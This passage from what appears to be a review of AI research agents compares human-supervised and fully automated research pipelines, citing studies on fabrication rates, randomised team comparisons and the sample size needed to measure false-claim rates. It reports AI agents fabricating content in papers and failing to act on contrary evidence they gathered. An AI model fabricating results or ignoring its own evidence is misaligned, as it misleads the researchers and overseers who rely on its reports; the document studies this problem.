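Chauhan proposes searchable databases of failed experiments, benchmarks that penalise the use of retracted papers, and a public description of the literature each AI scientist draws on. One example is a system that keeps its own reports out of future searches until a person has audited them. This would interrupt the loop whether or not the multipliers are right. But better records cannot solve the whole problem, because AI agents often fail to act on contrary evidence they have gathered themselves.

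### Full and partial automation compared

Few studies directly test whether human supervision reduces errors in AI research pipelines. Brodeur and colleagues provide the strongest comparison because they assigned teams at random. Teams that worked with AI did far better than teams that left the work to AI, but no better than teams that worked without it. The teams were checking existing research, so the experiment does not show which arrangement produces the fewest false claims in new research.

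Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups reached similar scores. The agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, and nobody guided them during the run. The result suggests that these agents did not need people to give them a direction, but it does not show whether supervision would have helped. People had chosen the faults, benchmarks and rules for both groups.

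The differences in fabrication that FabScore found between sources cannot be attributed to human involvement alone. The Agents4Science papers, on which people gave feedback, contained far more fabrications than those from FARS, which worked without human feedback, but the sources also differ in their research topics and probably in their models. The AI Scientist, another system without human feedback, started from working code that people had supplied, which may explain why it had fewer fabrications than MLR-Agent.

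A pipeline's design may matter as much as the amount of human involvement, since POPPER's fixed rule limited errors while self-criticism made them more common in *Propose, Critique, Falsify*.

None of these studies gave the same research questions to people alone, people with AI, and AI alone, and then tested the resulting claims on new data. Such a comparison would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-claim rate of 20% from one of 10%, researchers would need to test about 200 claims from each group, or 600 in total. That is more than twice the 274 claims that the SCORE programme tested in its large replication study.
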